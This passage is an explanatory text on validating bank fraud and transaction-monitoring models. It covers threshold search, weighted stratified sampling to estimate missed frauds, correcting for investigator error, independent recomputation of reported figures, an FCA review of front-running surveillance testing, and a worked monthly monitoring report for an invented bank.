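Banks also use samples to choose a threshold. In *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models*, a thesis written with the Dutch bank Rabobank, Vis (2022) compared ways to do this on synthetic data, using samples of 264 transactions. The method that needed the fewest reviews starts with a threshold in the middle of the range, samples below it, and then discards the half of the range that the result rules out. With 20 possible thresholds, this takes about five samples, or 1,320 reviews. The method could go wrong if risk doesn't fall steadily with the threshold, for example if launderers keep their deposits just under a limit they know.

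### Sampling more from risky groups

A bank can find more missed fraud with the same effort if it reviews a larger share of the payments that look risky. It divides the unflagged payments into groups, samples each at random, and multiplies each group's fraud rate by the group's size:

missed frauds ≈ Σ (size of group) × (frauds found / payments reviewed).

Here is how that might look with 3,000 reviews.

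| Score | Payments | Reviewed | Frauds found | Missed frauds each one stands for | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 4,000 | 800 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 48,000 | 1,200 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Below 0.20 | 946,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 946 | 0 |

The estimate is 350 missed frauds, so estimated recall is 600 / 950, or about 63%, close to the true 60%. Without the weights, extrapolating from 35 frauds in 3,000 reviews would give an estimate of more than 11,000 frauds among the unflagged payments. A simple random sample of 3,000 would probably have contained at most one fraud.

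Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lowest group. Finding no fraud in a sample of 1,000 is still consistent with about 2,800 frauds among the group's 946,000 payments, and finding a single fraud would have cut estimated recall to 32%. If the bank doesn't sample this group, it can't detect fraud that the model confidently scores as safe. It can reduce the uncertainty by splitting the group using information the model doesn't use, such as whether a second model disagrees.

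*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this kind of sampling and notes that if the classifier that forms the groups is poor, the weighted estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased, because people make the final decisions. How much grouping helps depends on the data. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested grouping on a language model that classifies a central bank's records of its talks with firms. With 60 records from each of ten groups, the spread of the recall estimates fell from 0.034 to 0.014.

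### Mistakes by the investigators

These calculations assume that investigators recognise every fraud in the sample. If they recognise only a share s, the upper bound from a clean sample of n reviews becomes about 3 / (n · s). If investigators recognise 55% of frauds, the bound from 300 clean reviews rises from 1% to 1.8%, and showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 54,000 clean reviews instead of 30,000.

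To measure s, the bank can mix known frauds into the sample. If investigators recognise 40 out of 50, s is about 80%, and the estimate of 350 missed frauds becomes 350 / 0.8, or about 440. The correction is rough, since 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true s of anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The known frauds should also be as hard to recognise as those the model misses, or the estimate of s will be too high.

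Mislabeling genuine payments as fraud distorts the estimate more in the large group of low-scoring payments. If an investigator mislabeled one genuine payment in 1,000, the estimate would rise by about 946 frauds. A second investigator should therefore check every payment labeled as fraud in this group, which takes little time because there are so few.

### Recomputing the reported figures

Whoever recomputes a figure should work from the original records and a written definition of the measure, not from the team's code or spreadsheet. Suppose the fraud team reports a precision of 30%, based on 600 frauds in 2,000 alerts. The person checking finds the same 600 frauds but 2,150 alerts, which gives 28%. When they compare lists of cases, they find that the team's query dropped 150 alerts that software had closed automatically, which the percentages alone would not have shown.

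In *Areas for improvement identified in transaction monitoring questionnaire*, a survey by Jersey's financial regulator (JFSC), 68% of respondents required a second reviewer to sign off each transaction monitoring review, though a sign-off does not mean the reviewer recomputed the result. Only 53% said they tested their monitoring methods before using them.

Recomputing every figure each month would take too long. A validator can instead choose two or three at random after the team has submitted its report, so that the team can't know which ones to prepare. Recomputation finds errors in queries, formulas and definitions, but it can't find a false outcome label, because the validator and the team use the same labels.

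### How nine investment banks tested one model

In 2023 the FCA reviewed how nine investment banks tested their surveillance for front-running, in which someone who knows about a client's order trades ahead of it to profit from the price change. Most banks had a formal procedure and ran some kind of test once a year. About half focused more on parameter settings, such as how large a price move has to be to raise an alert, than on the model's logic, code and data. Banks that tested settings separately generally did so more often than they tested the rest.

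Tuning the settings could not have repaired the faults at Firms A, B and C. Yearly testing is also slow to find faults. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time of year, it will last about six months on average before the next test, even if that test is certain to find it. With monthly tests, the average would be about two weeks.

The FCA acknowledges that it looked at one kind of alert at nine firms. Even if it had picked the firms at random, a result of four or five out of nine would be consistent with a share of anywhere from about 14% to 86% among all such banks. The review also gives no figures on how many faults the tests found, so it can't show which kind of testing works best.

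The FCA asks firms to consider whether frequent light tests would serve them better than occasional deep ones. A bank can do both by saving a few dozen test cases, rerunning them automatically after every change to the model, a threshold, a data feed or a vendor's list, and leaving the sampling and code review for a fuller test once or twice a year. The saved cases show only that the monitor still catches what it caught before, so someone has to keep adding new ones. Frequent tests that rely on statistical thresholds also need the corrections for repeated checking described earlier.

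### A one-page monitoring report

The report below covers September's card payments at an invented bank. The fraud team wrote it on 30 November, when the payments were 61 to 90 days old.

| Item | Figure | Basis and doubts | Who could have altered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Recall of at least 50%; at least 99% of each channel's payments received | Unchanged since January | Risk committee |
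| Coverage | 1,000,000 of 1,004,000 payments received (99.6%); telephone payments only 80% | Matched to the ledger by reference number; customers have disputed 12 of the 4,000 missing payments | Payments IT; finance |
| Alerts | 2,000, including 600 frauds; precision 30% | Second reviewers checked 100 verdicts and changed three | Analysts; head of fraud operations |
| Label maturity | 150 disputes so far on payments that raised no alert | At this age, earlier months had 75% of their eventual disputes | Disputes team |
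| Sampled misses | About 350; estimated recall 63% | 3,000 weighted reviews; low-scoring payments could hide up to 2,800 more | Sample investigators; the person who drew the sample |
| Test payments | 54 of 100 stopped | 96 received, 80 flagged, 60 recognised | Test team |
| Threshold | Raised from 0.78 to 0.80 on 1 September | 300 fewer alerts; the sample included 60 of these payments, and three were frauds | Head of fraud operations, with approval from model risk |
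| Recomputation | 598 frauds among the alerts, not 600 | Two verdicts changed after the team saved its figures | Validation team |

The telephone feed needs attention first. It is far below the 99% limit. Customers have disputed 0.3% of the payments missing from it, about 20 times the rate for monitored payments that raised no alert, so thieves may already have found the gap.

Disputes alone would put recall at 600 / 750, or 80%. That should fall to about 75% once all the disputes arrive. The sample's estimate is well below that, at 63%, probably because of unreported fraud. The best estimate is above the 50% limit, but the uncertainty about low-scoring payments means the bank can't rule out a breach.

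The higher threshold may have been a mistake. It saved £1,200 in reviews at £4 each, but the three frauds in the sample imply about 15 in total, which cost the bank about £3,000 at £200 each. Three cases are weak evidence, so the bank could review the other 240 payments for £960 before it decides.

The last column also shows that the head of fraud operations asked for the new threshold and manages the analysts whose verdicts determine precision. The people who investigate the sample should therefore report to someone else.
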